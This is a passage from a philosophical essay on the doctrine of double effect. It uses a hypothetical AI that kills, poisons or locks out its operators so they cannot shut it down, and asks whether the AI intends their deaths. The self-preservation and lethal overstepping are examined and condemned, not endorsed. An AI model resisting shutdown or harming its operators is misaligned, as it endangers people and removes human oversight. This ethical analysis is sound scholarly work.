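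Even if the AI doesn't intend the deaths, it may intend a serious injury. FitzPatrick claims that crushing the skull in the obstructed birth constitutes serious injury *or* death. If the AI in version B disables the operators by damaging their nerves, it intends that damage, which is a serious injury. A defender of the doctrine of double effect could therefore condemn B for the injury and treat the deaths as side effects. The defender would have weaker grounds for condemning the AI if it disabled the operators with a drug that felt like sleep and killed them a week later.

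FitzPatrick thinks the timing in version B separates the deaths from the intended means. If someone is cut on Monday and dies on Tuesday, the cutting can cause the death but can't constitute it. He accepts that shorter intervals will produce unclear cases, but says that dusk doesn't stop us from telling day from night. That is a fair general point about vague distinctions, but here his view makes the AI's intention depend on how quickly its weapon kills. Suppose two AIs care only about keeping their operators from the switch. One uses a bomb that kills at once, and the other uses a poison that paralyses at once and kills an hour later. On FitzPatrick's account, the first AI intends to kill and the second doesn't, even though neither cared which weapon it used.

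The account also applies to people who aren't obstacles. FitzPatrick considers an area bomber who flattens a district to kill one militant. He argues that obliterating an area constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it, so the bomber intends the civilians' deaths. He still thinks this is typically less bad than terror bombing, because the civilians are of no use to the area bomber. By the same reasoning, an AI that levelled a building to kill its operators would also intend the deaths of any visitors inside.

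This has a strange consequence for the deaths from industrial expansion, which look like side effects. If an AI boiled the oceans and people died of the heat, it would have caused their deaths without intending them. If it took apart the planet's surface with people still on it, the area bombing case suggests that it would have intended their deaths. The AI's attitude to people probably does not differ in any important way between the two cases.

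### McMahan's parity argument

McMahan objects that both arguments for the view that the terror bomber intends death apply equally to self-defence. If killing civilians is the bomber's means of making them seem dead, then killing the attacker is presumably the means by which the defender with the flame-thrower incapacitates him. If the civilians' deaths are too close to their seeming dead for the bomber to intend one without the other, then the attacker's death is presumably too close to his incapacity as well. But McMahan finds it plausible that the defender needn't intend to kill, so he concludes that neither argument is likely to show that the terror bomber must intend to kill.

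This objection applies directly to the shutdown case, since the AI in version A resembles the defender more than the terror bomber. But the argument shows only that either both the defender and the terror bomber intend death or neither does. Someone who is confident that the terror bomber intends death can conclude that the defender does too. That conclusion is a serious problem for followers of Aquinas, who believe private people may never kill intentionally, but a small one for most other people. McMahan describes a second defender who faces the latest in a series of attacks by the same man, and who fires intending to kill him so that he can never attack again. Most of us, he says, think this is permissible. If it is, we can accept that the first defender intends to kill and still think that he acts well, because we can say that the attacker's guilt justifies the killing.

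The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends Kagan's argument about the soldier on the grenade to people who defend themselves with overwhelming, lethal force, and suggests that they too intend the harm as a means. This does not justify the AI's actions, because its operators are innocent.

There is also some reason to distrust the intuition McMahan relies on. According to the same encyclopedia entry, research by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say an agent brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. We approve of the defender, which may make us reluctant to say he means to kill. Suppose a burglar finds a guard standing in the only exit, turns a flame-thrower on him, and later says he meant only to get past. I doubt many juries would find this convincing, yet the burglar's plan has the same structure as the defender's, and the burglar is a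 much better match for the AI.

FitzPatrick could reply that McMahan's example isn't specific enough. If the fire stops the attacker through pain and shock, and he dies of his burns the next day, he is like the man with the knife wound. If nothing stops him until he is dead, he is like the man whom the woman shoots to kill. McMahan says only that the defender kills the attacker in the process of incapacitating him, which fits both cases. This reply weakens the parity argument against FitzPatrick, since his account can divide self-defence cases in a principled way. But it doesn't help anyone who holds that the AI in version A intends to kill and that a defender who stops his attacker in exactly the same way does not.

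### Why the proposed criteria fall short

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), the philosophers Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that the solutions proposed for the problem of closeness fall short. Delaney's concession about complex intentions came in response to their criticism. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, a dissertation which refers to their work for many of the known difficulties, goes through several criteria:

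- **Identity.** Perhaps an agent intends a harm if it is the same event as the intended means. This runs into the same trouble with the trolley as the test about acts that FitzPatrick rejects. And even if there is only one event, an agent can intend it under one description and not another.
- **Logical necessity.** Perhaps the means must make the harm logically unavoidable. Then someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley needn't intend to kill him, because a miracle could save him.
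- **Inconceivability.** Bennett considered whether an ordinary person would find it inconceivable that the harm didn't follow. But it is just as hard to conceive of a person trapped on the side track surviving. What people find conceivable also changes with medicine. Before penicillin, few would have expected anyone to survive gangrene.
- **A virtuous person's reaction.** Ralph Wedgwood suggests asking how a virtuous person would react to the intended state of affairs if she knew how such things usually turn out but not the details of the case. Her reaction depends on the description. The news that someone diverted a trolley might bore her, but the news that someone diverted it towards a trapped man would horrify her.

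The last of these problems arises for the AI too. We could describe what the AI brought about in version A as "the operators can no longer reach the controls", which sounds harmless, or as "the operators have stopped breathing", which does not. The criterion was supposed to determine which description to use.

Markoč has two objections to FitzPatrick. One is that "natural constitution" is only causation under another name. FitzPatrick gives examples instead of a full definition, and Markoč takes him to mean that one state brings about another through physical laws in normal conditions. On that reading, diverting the trolley would constitute killing the person on the side track. This seems unfair to FitzPatrick, because a man's being killed consists in his being in pieces, which is a condition of the man himself, while the trolley's position is not a condition of anyone.

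The other objection is harder to answer. Even if one state constitutes another, it doesn't follow that someone who intends the first intends the second. A bystander who saves five people knows that five is a prime number, but she doesn't intend to save a prime number of people. The explorers likewise know that a man in pieces is a dead man, so we need a further reason to say that they intend his death. The natural one is that death matters in a way that prime numbers don't. But that is a moral reason, and using it to decide what the explorers intend comes close to the backsolving that Delaney warned against. FitzPatrick has found a real difference between the cave and the trolley, but it is less clear that the difference lies in what the agents intend.

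Others are still looking for a solution. Stuchlik (2017) replies to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection remains unsolved. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, rejects the search for a metaphysics of closeness and holds that our ordinary shared understanding settles what counts as doing an action. This gives an easy answer in version A, because almost anyone would say that the AI set out to kill its operators. It is less helpful in B, where people might say that the AI set out to disable them or that it set out to poison them.

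### Pruss on what a plan accomplishes

Pruss deals with the problem differently, by no longer asking only what the agent intends. He begins with a case that his own reply to Bennett doesn't resolve. A truthful magnate promises to give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. That turns out to be the zookeeper. You shoot him and explain that you intended to kill a mammal and that his being human was irrelevant to you.

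The excuse is outrageous, but Pruss thinks it describes your intention correctly, because the zookeeper's being human does nothing to explain why you shot him. He concludes that the traditional principle needs to change. In his version, an action is intrinsically wrong because of a basic evil that results from it if and only if the agent *accomplishes* that evil. A basic evil is something bad in itself, such as a death. An agent accomplishes whatever in the world actually fulfils the agent's plan, including the means, however the agent thinks of it.

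For example, suppose Marcus kills Cicero to help Tully, a writer he believes is Cicero's rival, but Cicero and Tully are the same man. Marcus never intended Tully's death, but he accomplished it, because it was the same event as the death he planned. A plan can also leave details open. Suppose a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it literally. If the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices, the executive has accomplished the bombing. She is responsible for it, but according to Pruss she didn't intend it, even if she knew it was coming, because she didn't care how the subordinate won the contract.

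Pruss's account fits AI systems rather well. The strict view had trouble with an AI whose plan contained only the step "remove the operators", without distinguishing between killing and disabling them. On Pruss's account, we needn't decide which the AI intended. In version A, the operators' deaths removed them, so the AI accomplished their deaths. The same would be true if it had told another AI system to make sure nobody interfered, and that system had killed them. In version B, disabling the operators fulfils the plan, and their deaths are a further result, like the worms' feeding on Cicero's body.

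The weak point is the claim that the deaths fulfilled the plan. Someone who agrees with Bennett could say that the plan called only for the operators to be out of action until the project ended, and that this temporary state is not the same as their deaths. Pruss admits that he hasn't worked out how to tell one accomplishment from another, and calls this a crucial question for future work. His principle therefore moves the problem of closeness from psychology to metaphysics, where it may be no easier. If the principle works, it shows only that the AI can be guilty of the deaths, in the way that matters to the doctrine of double effect, without having intended them.

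Pruss illustrates a further limit with a case in which someone throws a bystander in front of a trolley to stop it. The thrower plans for the bystander's body to absorb the trolley's energy. That absorption causes the bystander's death, and a cause is never identical with its effect, so the thrower has not accomplished the death. Pruss thinks the act is still wrong, but because the thrower has accomplished a grave danger to an innocent person who didn't consent to it, which is typically wrong even if the danger isn't a basic evil. In version B, the AI's plan requires it to do something to the operators' bodies that will later kill them, so it has accomplished their being in mortal danger but not their deaths.

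## The view that targeting people matters, whether or not death is intended

Whether an AI intends its operators' deaths may not matter if something else it clearly intends is objectionable enough. Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) revised the doctrine of double effect this way. Quinn was willing to grant Bennett's point that the terror bomber need not strictly intend his victims to die. But the bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit them, because his plan depends on it. Quinn thought this made the raid harder to justify than one that killed as many people as a by-product.

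### Direct and indirect agency

Quinn calls acts like the terror bomber's "direct agency". In direct agency, people are harmed at least partly by the agent's "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose", and their involvement is what furthers it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). All other harmful agency is indirect: the agent either doesn't plan to involve the victims in this way, or does, but the planned involvement doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn holds that, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, though a large enough benefit can still justify it.

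On Quinn's view, the harm itself need not be useful to the agent or closely tied to whatever is useful, so Quinn could do without Foot's notion of closeness. The terror bomber harms people directly because he needs them under his bombs, while the tactical bomber harms the people near his target indirectly because he has no use for them.

Fischer and colleagues set out another of Quinn's comparisons, in which a new disease threatens people's lives and doctors lack the resources to treat everyone. In one hospital, the doctors treat only the patients who are easiest to cure. In another, they leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to learn more about the disease. The doctors studying the disease need those patients to stay ill, so their agency is direct. The doctors saving resources don't need anything from the patients they turn away.

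Quinn wrote of "involving" people rather than affecting them because of a case he attributes to David Lewis. A bomber knows that the enemy's leaders will see the flash above a city and conclude that the city is gone. The flash comes an instant before the blast reaches anyone, so nothing that physically happens to the civilians helps the bomber. Quinn still counts this as direct agency, because the bomber's plan is to explode bombs over the civilians.

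On Quinn's view, versions A and B of the shutdown case are both direct agency, regardless of how quickly the poison works or whether death or an earlier paralysis kept the operators from the switch. This is an advantage over the strict view and FitzPatrick's account, both of which make timing matter more than it seems it should. By contrast, an AI whose factories overheat the planet harms people indirectly, since its plan doesn't involve them.

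Some deaths during an industrial expansion are harder to classify as direct or indirect harm. *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), a blog summary of Quinn's paper, reports his suggestion that driving or shooting through hostages to reach a criminal doesn't harm them directly, because we would drive or shoot in the same way if they weren't there. By this test, the AI in the shutdown case harms the operators directly, since without them it would have no reason to release the poison. An AI whose machines drive through a crowd on a building site doesn't harm the crowd directly, but it would if it poisoned them first to clear the way. It is hard to believe that the people in the crowd have much less to complain about when the machines run them over. Quinn did say that his doctrine should raise the barrier against direct agency and not make anyone more tolerant of the indirect kind,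 which eases this worry a little.

### Removing people and using them

Quinn also distinguished two forms of direct agency. Direct agency is opportunistic when the agent gains from the victim's presence, as the terror bomber and the doctors studying the disease do. It is eliminative when the agent removes a difficulty that the victim presents. According to the blog summary, Quinn's example of elimination is the obstructed birth, and the distinction may explain why many people judge that case differently from the bombing.

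An AI that disables or kills its operators so that they can't switch it off acts eliminatively. An AI would act opportunistically if it forced people to work in its data centres, used their bodies as raw material, or killed one engineer to frighten the others.

The argument for judging eliminative harm less severely comes from Quinn's explanation of why direct agency is worse. He defends the doctrine on loosely Kantian grounds, arguing that the agent, besides causing harm, presumes that the victim is available for its purposes. If someone can be useful only by losing their life, bodily integrity or freedom, Quinn says, they should normally serve the goal only if they choose to. The terror bomber makes civilians serve his war effort, whereas an AI that kills its operators to remove an obstacle has no use for them and would do just as well if they had never existed. If the main wrong is making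 people serve you, the AI has not done that wrong.

Quinn's explanation still partly covers eliminative harm, because he also says that the direct agent views its victims as "material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". That describes fairly well how an AI treats operators it paralyses, even though it has no use for them afterwards.

Fischer and colleagues think that the explanation doesn't favour indirect agency either. In one of their cases, a bomb is about to go off beside some valuable books. We ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to fetch the box it is in, and she dies carrying it away, so we have harmed her directly. In another case, we carry the bomb across the library ourselves, leave it on the table where Mary is working, and run. Our agency is indirect because her presence does nothing for us. But what we do is no easier to justify, and they observe that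 our treatment of her is so objectionable partly because her death is pointless. This seems right. An AI that knowingly dumps poisonous waste beside a town because it is the nearest place treats the townspeople much as we treat Mary in the second case.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, doubts that an agent's attitude to its victims can make its acts wrong. She imagines a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a sixth person for organs. He would do it with little compunction, but he lets the five die because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. His reason for refraining depends on his seeing the sixth person as available for use. If acting from that attitude makes an act wrong, then it is wrong for the surgeon to spare the sixth person. But most people think he may do so, whatever his motives.

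A defender of Quinn could answer that the attitude has to guide what the agent does to the victim, and the surgeon does nothing to the sixth person. Reibetanz also concedes that the attitude may be a good test of character, and that may be the more useful test for an AI. Someone deciding whether to keep a system running will want to know how it is disposed to treat people, as well as whether its last act was permissible.

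### Jack and Sam

Quinn's definition faces a different problem when an agent removes someone gently. Fischer and colleagues describe Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. He gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at the coffeehouse. In the relevant version, Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will hit and kill Sam, as one then does.

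Jack has removed an obstacle. An AI could do the same by sending its operators a false message calling them to another office, knowing the bridge on the way was about to collapse. The AI would only need them to leave the building.

On Quinn's definition, Jack's agency is direct, because he deliberately gets Sam to leave to be alone with Mary, and Sam dies as a result. Fischer and colleagues think this classification is plainly wrong. They think Jack's motives have the same structure as the tactical bomber's, since Sam's death is not part of what Jack is trying to achieve, though they don't say that he acts permissibly.

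Quinn could tighten the definition by requiring the harm to come from precisely the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. Jack's agency would then be indirect, because Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the road killed Sam. The same change would also make the terror bomber's agency indirect, because the civilians only have to seem dead to serve his purpose. To classify Jack as indirect and the terror bomber as direct, Quinn would have to specify how tight the connection must be between the useful involvement and the harm, which is the problem of closeness again.

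The tighter definition would also remove his advantage in the shutdown case. In version B, disabling the operators served the AI, and a later effect of the same poison killed them, so the AI's agency would be indirect. Even version A would be doubtful, because the AI benefited from the operators being unable to act, and it might have achieved that without killing them.

A better reply is to keep the looser definition and accept that Jack harms Sam directly. Jack's motives differ from the tactical bomber's because his plan is entirely about Sam, while the bomber's plan has nothing to do with the civilians. If Sam had already gone home, Jack would have had no reason to tell the story. It doesn't seem absurd that someone who sends a man to his death to get him out of the way needs a somewhat better excuse than someone who fails to spare a bystander.

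This reply doesn't help with another of their characters, Bill, who hates Sam and needs him dead. Bill expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam, but waits in the car park to run him over if they don't. Sam notices Bill's flashy car, swerves onto a railway line, and a train kills him. What Bill planned for Sam never happened, so it can't have contributed to the death. Quinn therefore has to call Bill's agency indirect and Jack's direct, which is the reverse of what anyone would expect. Similarly, if an AI sent armed drones after its operators and one operator fell down the stairs when he saw the drones coming, Quinn would have to say that the AI harmed him only indirectly.

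### McMahan's revision

McMahan thinks Quinn's proposal is the most promising version of the doctrine but condemns too much. Suppose it begins to rain and you ask your uncle to run out and close your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. You deliberately involved him in something that served your purpose, and he died as a result. A court that summons someone for jury duty also deliberately involves her in its plans and so restricts her liberty. Neither act deserves the special objection Quinn has in mind.

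Quinn anticipated cases like the jury summons. He restricted the doctrine to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended, so a bad intention strengthens an existing right but can't create a new one. Asking your uncle to close the windows doesn't violate any right, and a jury summons generally doesn't either.

The restriction then excuses too much. McMahan changes the story so that you still only ask your uncle to go into the storm and close some windows, but you hope that lightning will strike him because you are desperate for your inheritance. If the request didn't violate his rights when you meant well, it can't violate them now, because Quinn doesn't allow intention to make that difference by itself. Quinn therefore has no special objection to your behaviour, although your intention seems to change its moral character completely.

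McMahan makes the same point about failing to help. A passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. Helping him would expose her to a small risk of a fatal infection. If she refuses for that reason, she violates no right. In a second version, she is willing to take the risk until she notices his organ donor's card, and then leaves him to die because two of her friends need transplants. That is much worse, but Quinn can say so only if the victim had a right to her help. McMahan argues that needing help is not enough to give someone a right to it.

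An AI could remove an obstacle in this way too. Suppose an operator collapses at his desk and the AI doesn't call an ambulance because he was about to switch it off. Under Quinn's restriction, it matters whether he had a right to the AI's help. He might well have had one if the company installed the AI partly to watch over its staff. But the AI's reason for staying silent seems objectionable even if nobody gave it that job.

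McMahan's solution is to drop the restriction and look at what the agent intends and believes, not at what actually happens. On his version, an act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent intends to affect or involve someone in its plans and strictly intends an effect on that person that meets one of these conditions:

- The effect is itself bad for the person.
- The effect isn't a harm under the description the agent has in mind, but the agent believes that it is one under another description.
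- The agent believes that the effect is enough, in the circumstances, to cause the person a significant harm or a high probability of one.

On this view, the presumption against direct acts is stronger than the presumption against indirect ones. The greedy nephew's act is direct because he intends to expose his uncle to a risk of death, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. The innocent request is not direct, because the nephew doesn't want his uncle exposed to danger and the risk is tiny. Bill's agency is also direct, because the train makes no difference to what he was trying to do.

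Versions A and B both still count as direct agency. In A, the AI intends the operators to be unable to act and knows that their deaths will be what stops them. In B, it intends to disable them and believes that whatever disables them will also kill them. Jack's agency is also direct if he believes that the drive he has arranged will probably kill Sam. Version C is direct agency only if losing access to the system is itself bad for the operators or the AI expects it to lead to something bad for them.

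This revision handles the cases better than Quinn's original. It is still somewhat vague, because someone has to decide which harms are significant and how high a probability must be. But people make such decisions about risk all the time, and these decisions are easier than deciding whether being in pieces is close enough to being dead. The main drawback is that the classification depends on what the agent believes. An AI that had never considered whether its gas was lethal would not meet the third condition, though knocking people out without their consent is probably bad enough to meet the first.

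McMahan accepts that the jury summons is harmful direct agency, so he still has to account for it. He introduces "nullifiers", factors that cancel the usual significance of intention. One applies when the agent intends for someone only what is already that person's duty, as with jury service. Others are consent and guilt. On this view, the man with the flame-thrower harms his attacker directly whether or not he intends to kill him, and the attacker's guilt justifies the harm.

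### Support for Quinn's distinction

*Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless 2014) defends a view closer to the original. It keeps Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency but states more carefully when to compare the two. The comparison applies when an agent can achieve a good only if someone is harmed, the harm is the smallest that will suffice, and the agent foresees it. In such cases, if all else is equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency.

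With these conditions, an unforeseen accident on the way to the coffeehouse is no longer a counterexample. They also exclude the AI in the shutdown case, which could have locked the operators out instead of killing them.

Some psychological evidence also supports Quinn's version. In *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), who is not the author of the account of causing and constituting, examined experiments about runaway trolleys. Participants usually say that a bystander may switch a trolley onto a side track, killing one person to save five, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop it with his body. On the strict view, neither act has to involve intending harm, so people who judged by strict intention should object no more to the push than to the switch. Quinn's version predicts the stronger objection to the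 push, because that plan works by putting the man in front of the trolley.

Fitzpatrick concludes that a version of Quinn's account fits the data better than the strict view or closeness does, though he doesn't think it answers every criticism based on the experiments. But the large man is a resource, so objections to using his body don't show what people would think about killing someone who was merely an obstacle.

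### Obstacles who have done nothing wrong

Many philosophers of war and self-defence accept that eliminative killing is easier to justify than opportunistic killing. Walen (2017), in *Eliminative Killing and the Targeting of Noncombatants*, calls this the standard line. Seth Lazar relies on it in his book *Sparing Civilians*, and Walen quotes a rough figure from him. Lazar suggests that someone might be permitted to kill one person eliminatively, even one with full rights, to save four lives besides their own, but would need to save more, perhaps many more, to kill opportunistically.

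Lazar uses "eliminative" more broadly than Quinn did, for any case in which the killer could have achieved the same ends if the victim had been absent. Tramel (2017), reviewing Lazar's *Sparing Civilians*, explains that this includes the person on the side track, whose death Quinn would have classified as indirect. It would also include people who die from an AI's waste heat. Lazar's figure may therefore owe much of its plausibility to trolley cases, in which the agent isn't trying to do anything to the victim.

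It looks less plausible when the victim is an obstacle. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, reports a case from McMahan in which you are running from a maniac and an innocent bystander is blocking the only bridge. Pushing him off would be eliminative, but it is obviously wrong. Now suppose five people are running and the bystander still can't move in time. Lazar's figure implies they might be permitted to push him to his death. Some people will accept this, but it is much harder to accept than switching the trolley.

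Much of the apparent leniency towards eliminative killing probably comes from self-defence cases, where the person in the way is usually attacking someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two justifications for harming people. A person is liable to harm when he has no right against it in the circumstances, as when he is trying to murder someone. If he is not liable, harming him requires a lesser-evil justification, which overrides his right only if the good achieved is much greater than the harm.

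The main accounts of liability disagree about whether a person must be culpable, or merely responsible, for the threat he poses, but they all assume that he must threaten to wrong someone. Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich have recently challenged that assumption, arguing that it is enough for him to act impermissibly. Operators who shut down a system they are entitled to shut down neither threaten to wrong anyone nor act impermissibly, so they aren't liable to any harm on these accounts. Someone could object that an advanced AI might have a right not to be switched off. If it did, its operators might not be entitled to stop it, and the case would be closer to self-defence. But such a right would need an independent argument, because the AI's wish to finish its project doesn't establish it.

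Judith Jarvis Thomson had the most permissive of these accounts. She held that even someone whom the wind has blown down a well may lose the right not to be killed if she is about to crush the person at the bottom. But Thomson too rejected killing innocent people who merely block an escape. Helen Frowe argues that Thomson's account can't easily rule this out. Someone who maliciously blocks the way out of a fire is surely liable to harm, and if only his causal role makes him liable, an innocent person in the same place should be liable as well. This looks like a good reason to think that causal role isn't enough for liability, rather than to accept killing innocent people who block an escape.

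Jonathan Quong relies on Quinn's distinction to explain why we may kill innocent people who threaten our lives but not innocent bystanders, so he needs an answer to the bridge case. According to Ross, Quong replies that killing the man on the bridge is opportunistic because the man has a rightful claim to the space he occupies and you can't survive without taking it from him. More generally, Quong thinks we treat someone as a mere means if we kill them when we couldn't survive without them "or something else to which they have a rightful claim".

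In the shutdown case, the AI needs computers to finish its project. If the operators own those computers, or have the right to decide what runs on them, then by killing the operators the AI takes something of theirs that it needs. Quong would presumably have to call this opportunistic, and the lighter judgement would not apply. However, his reply depends heavily on property. If the computers belonged to someone else, the AI would still be killing its operators, who would be just as innocent. Ross doubts that a person's rights over his own body extend to the space around it in the way that Quong needs.

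Ross goes further and denies that there is any reason to think opportunistic killings are generally worse. The shutdown case gives him some support. Suppose one AI kills ten operators because they could switch it off, and another kills ten because it wants the materials in their bodies. Being turned into components may be an extra indignity, but it seems minor beside the ten deaths, and it is hard to imagine an operator caring much which of the two AIs killed her.

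The AI might also have both reasons, for example if it killed its operators to keep them from the switch and to warn their colleagues not to try. Walen argues that motives matter only slightly to whether an act is permissible. He describes a bystander who turns a trolley away from five people and is glad to do it because she hates the man on the side track. She commits at most a minor wrong, since turning the trolley was justified anyway. If she had sent the trolley at him when nobody was on the other track, she would be a murderer. The AI's act doesn't save five people, so on Walen's view it matters mainly that nothing justifies the killing, whichever reason was stronger.

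## The view that no sharp line exists

Walen gives an agent's motives only a small part in deciding whether an act is permissible. Other philosophers doubt that we should ask what the agent intended at all. Some think that "did the AI intend its operators' deaths?" has no stable answer once we try to separate a death from the incapacity it brings. Others think the question may have an answer, but that the answer doesn't affect whether the AI acted permissibly. These two views are independent and rest on quite different arguments.

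### A dilemma for double effect

Harrison Lee's *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025) surveys the forms of the closeness objection, which he thinks philosophers have not distinguished carefully enough. He argues that the strongest may be a dilemma based on two of them, and that nobody has solved it. John Schwenkler also presents closeness as a dilemma, in a review of Stuchlik's *Intention and Wrongdoing*. He starts from Bennett's terror bomber, who could claim to intend only that the civilians appear dead. Defenders of double effect can reject this claim by saying that an intention includes every significant effect close enough to the agent's plan. Otherwise they must accept the bomber's claim and admit that intention matters less to moral reasoning than they had said.

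Broadening what counts as intended is risky because it is hard to know where to stop. In *Four Objections to a Broad Scope Theory of Intention* (2021), Lee argues that some broad views held by followers of Aquinas imply that we intend every consequence we expect. The tactical bomber would then intend the children's deaths, and the contrast between the pilots would disappear. Lee adds that people would also intend all the good they expected to do. On such a view, if an AI killed its operators and expected their deputies to be promoted, it would have intended the promotions.

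Lee himself thinks intentions are narrow. His dissertation, as Baylor University summarises it, argues that rules against intending harm therefore fail to give the verdicts people want in the standard cases. The shutdown case shows how this could happen. If the AI in version A intends only that its operators be unable to interfere, a rule against intending death doesn't apply to it. A rule against intending incapacity would apply, but it would also prohibit version C, in which the AI locks the operators out and nobody gets hurt.

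Quinn tried to avoid this choice. He accepted that the bomber's intention is narrow and still held that intention matters morally, but he changed the relevant intention from harming people to involving them. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* makes a similar attempt. It argues that agents often intend a causal process as well as its result, and that any harm they foresee coming directly from that process is morally equivalent to an intended harm. The terror bomber intends a process that involves blowing up civilians, while the tactical bomber intends one that involves blowing up a factory that happens to have civilians nearby.

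On this account, the AI is as answerable for the deaths in version A as if it had strictly intended them, and probably for those in version B too, since the same poison disables the operators and kills them. But the answer now depends on what counts as "directly", where before it depended on what counts as "close". A poison that kills within the hour seems direct enough, but it is less clear whether one that weakens the heart and kills ten years later is.

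### Why a vague line may be enough

In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) argues that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. According to Schwenkler, he first defends the narrow conception of intention and argues that it doesn't excuse the terror bomber. He then uses real and imagined cases to show that serious moral thinking depends on the distinction between intended and incidental harm. Schwenkler used to think closeness was an extremely serious problem for double effect, but after reading the chapter he thought it "most likely spurious". Whitley Kaufman (2022), another reviewer of the book, also found its defence of the doctrine convincing. Lee, writing later, still considers his dilemma unsolved.

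Stuchlik, drawing on Anscombe, holds that an intention sets a standard of success for what the agent does. This helps a little with version A. If the step the AI adopted was to kill the operators, and one of them survived in a coma, then that step failed even though the project went ahead. We can see this without a measure of closeness, but only if we know which step the AI adopted, and we may not be able to find out.

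Even if Stuchlik is wrong and nobody ever finds a good criterion, there may still be a distinction. People know whether they have climbed a mountain even though nobody can say exactly where it ends. An AI that wants its operators dead for its own satisfaction clearly intends their deaths. An AI whose waste heat kills strangers who appear nowhere in its plans clearly doesn't intend theirs. The arguments about closeness don't cast doubt on either verdict. They raise doubts about the cases in between, where an AI deliberately does something to people and it is unclear whether it intended their deaths or only their incapacity.

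Chappell would leave such cases to our ordinary understanding of what counts as doing a given action, which can be vague and still be useful. Vagueness is a bigger problem for versions of the doctrine that absolutely forbid intended killing of the innocent than for those that set only a presumption against intended harm. Under an absolute ban, a great deal depends on which side of an unclear line the AI's act falls, whereas a presumption can weaken gradually as the case becomes less clear.

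### What the bomber stories leave out

Di Nucci raises a different objection in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Philosophers describe what each pilot is trying to do but not what he believes about the other pilot's plan, and Di Nucci argues that this omission undermines the example. Each pilot may or may not believe that killing the children will weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying the munitions will, which makes sixteen combinations for the two pilots. In twelve of them, at least one pilot is irrational because he carries out a plan he doesn't believe will work.

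In one of the remaining four, both pilots believe that either plan would work. They have the same goal and the same beliefs, so it is puzzling how they form different intentions. It is also puzzling that the terror bomber sets out to kill children when he thinks destroying the munitions would work just as well. Di Nucci suggests that the terror bomber breaks a simple moral rule. If only one of two ways to achieve your legitimate goal involves killing children, you shouldn't choose it. In his view, this rule explains why the terror bomber acts worse, and the doctrine of double effect adds nothing.

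This isn't quite fair to the doctrine. In the standard story, bombing the munitions kills the same children, so the terror bomber's choice is worse only in what he aims at. Di Nucci anticipates this objection and answers that the pilot's attitudes to the two options may differ in more than intending one and foreseeing the other, but it is hard to see what other difference would be enough.

The rule works much better in the shutdown case, where the options have different results. Suppose an AI believes it could protect its project by locking its operators out, and kills them anyway. It has chosen an option that causes deaths over one that doesn't, and we can condemn that choice whatever we decide about its intentions.

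Di Nucci thinks it more natural to suppose that each pilot believes only his own plan would work. In that case, the tactical bomber might well have bombed the children if he had shared the terror bomber's beliefs. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose version of the story Di Nucci discusses, similarly allows that the tactical bomber may be no less inclined to bomb the school if that is the only raid available. Di Nucci concludes that we have no reason to judge the two pilots differently. Since the same things happen in both cases, he doubts that their acts can differ morally if the pilots don't.

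That last step is doubtful. A cashier who would steal if she thought nobody counted the till has still not stolen anything. We usually judge an act by what the person did and tried to do, and nearly everyone would do something terrible given strange enough beliefs.

The argument is more worrying when applied to an AI's character. An AI that locked its operators out because it expected the lockout to hold (version C) may be just as ready to kill as one that killed them because it expected a lockout to fail (version A). The two systems may differ only in that expectation.

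Di Nucci also considers a version of the bombing in which the enemy keeps its munitions underneath the school, so the bombs have to go through the children to reach them. The children are physically between the bombs and the munitions, much as the large man pushed off the bridge is between the trolley and the five people it would hit. Yet the tactical bomber still seems only to foresee their deaths, and Di Nucci thinks it awkward for the doctrine to forbid the push and permit the raid. An AI could create the same uncertainty by blowing up a control room with the switch and the operators inside, because it might intend to destroy the switch, the operators or both.

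Versions A and B of the shutdown case leave out many of the facts that Di Nucci finds missing from the bomber story. They don't specify whether the AI knew it could lock the operators out, whether it expected a lockout to last, or what it would have done if an operator had moved to another building. Without these details, confident verdicts about the AI's intentions are partly guesses.

But a story can leave open a question that would have an answer in a real case. If a novel never mentions whether its hero had breakfast, there may be no answer, but a real man either ate or didn't. Similarly, if a real AI compared killing its operators with locking them out, it did so whether or not anyone knows about it. The only exception is an AI whose planning never distinguished between the two, in which case there may be nothing further to find out.

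### Disapproval and the word "intentionally"

Di Nucci reports that his experiments found no evidence that people see a moral difference between the two bombers. Better-known experiments suggest that people's moral opinions influence what they call intentional.

In the main story of Knobe's *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. A second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

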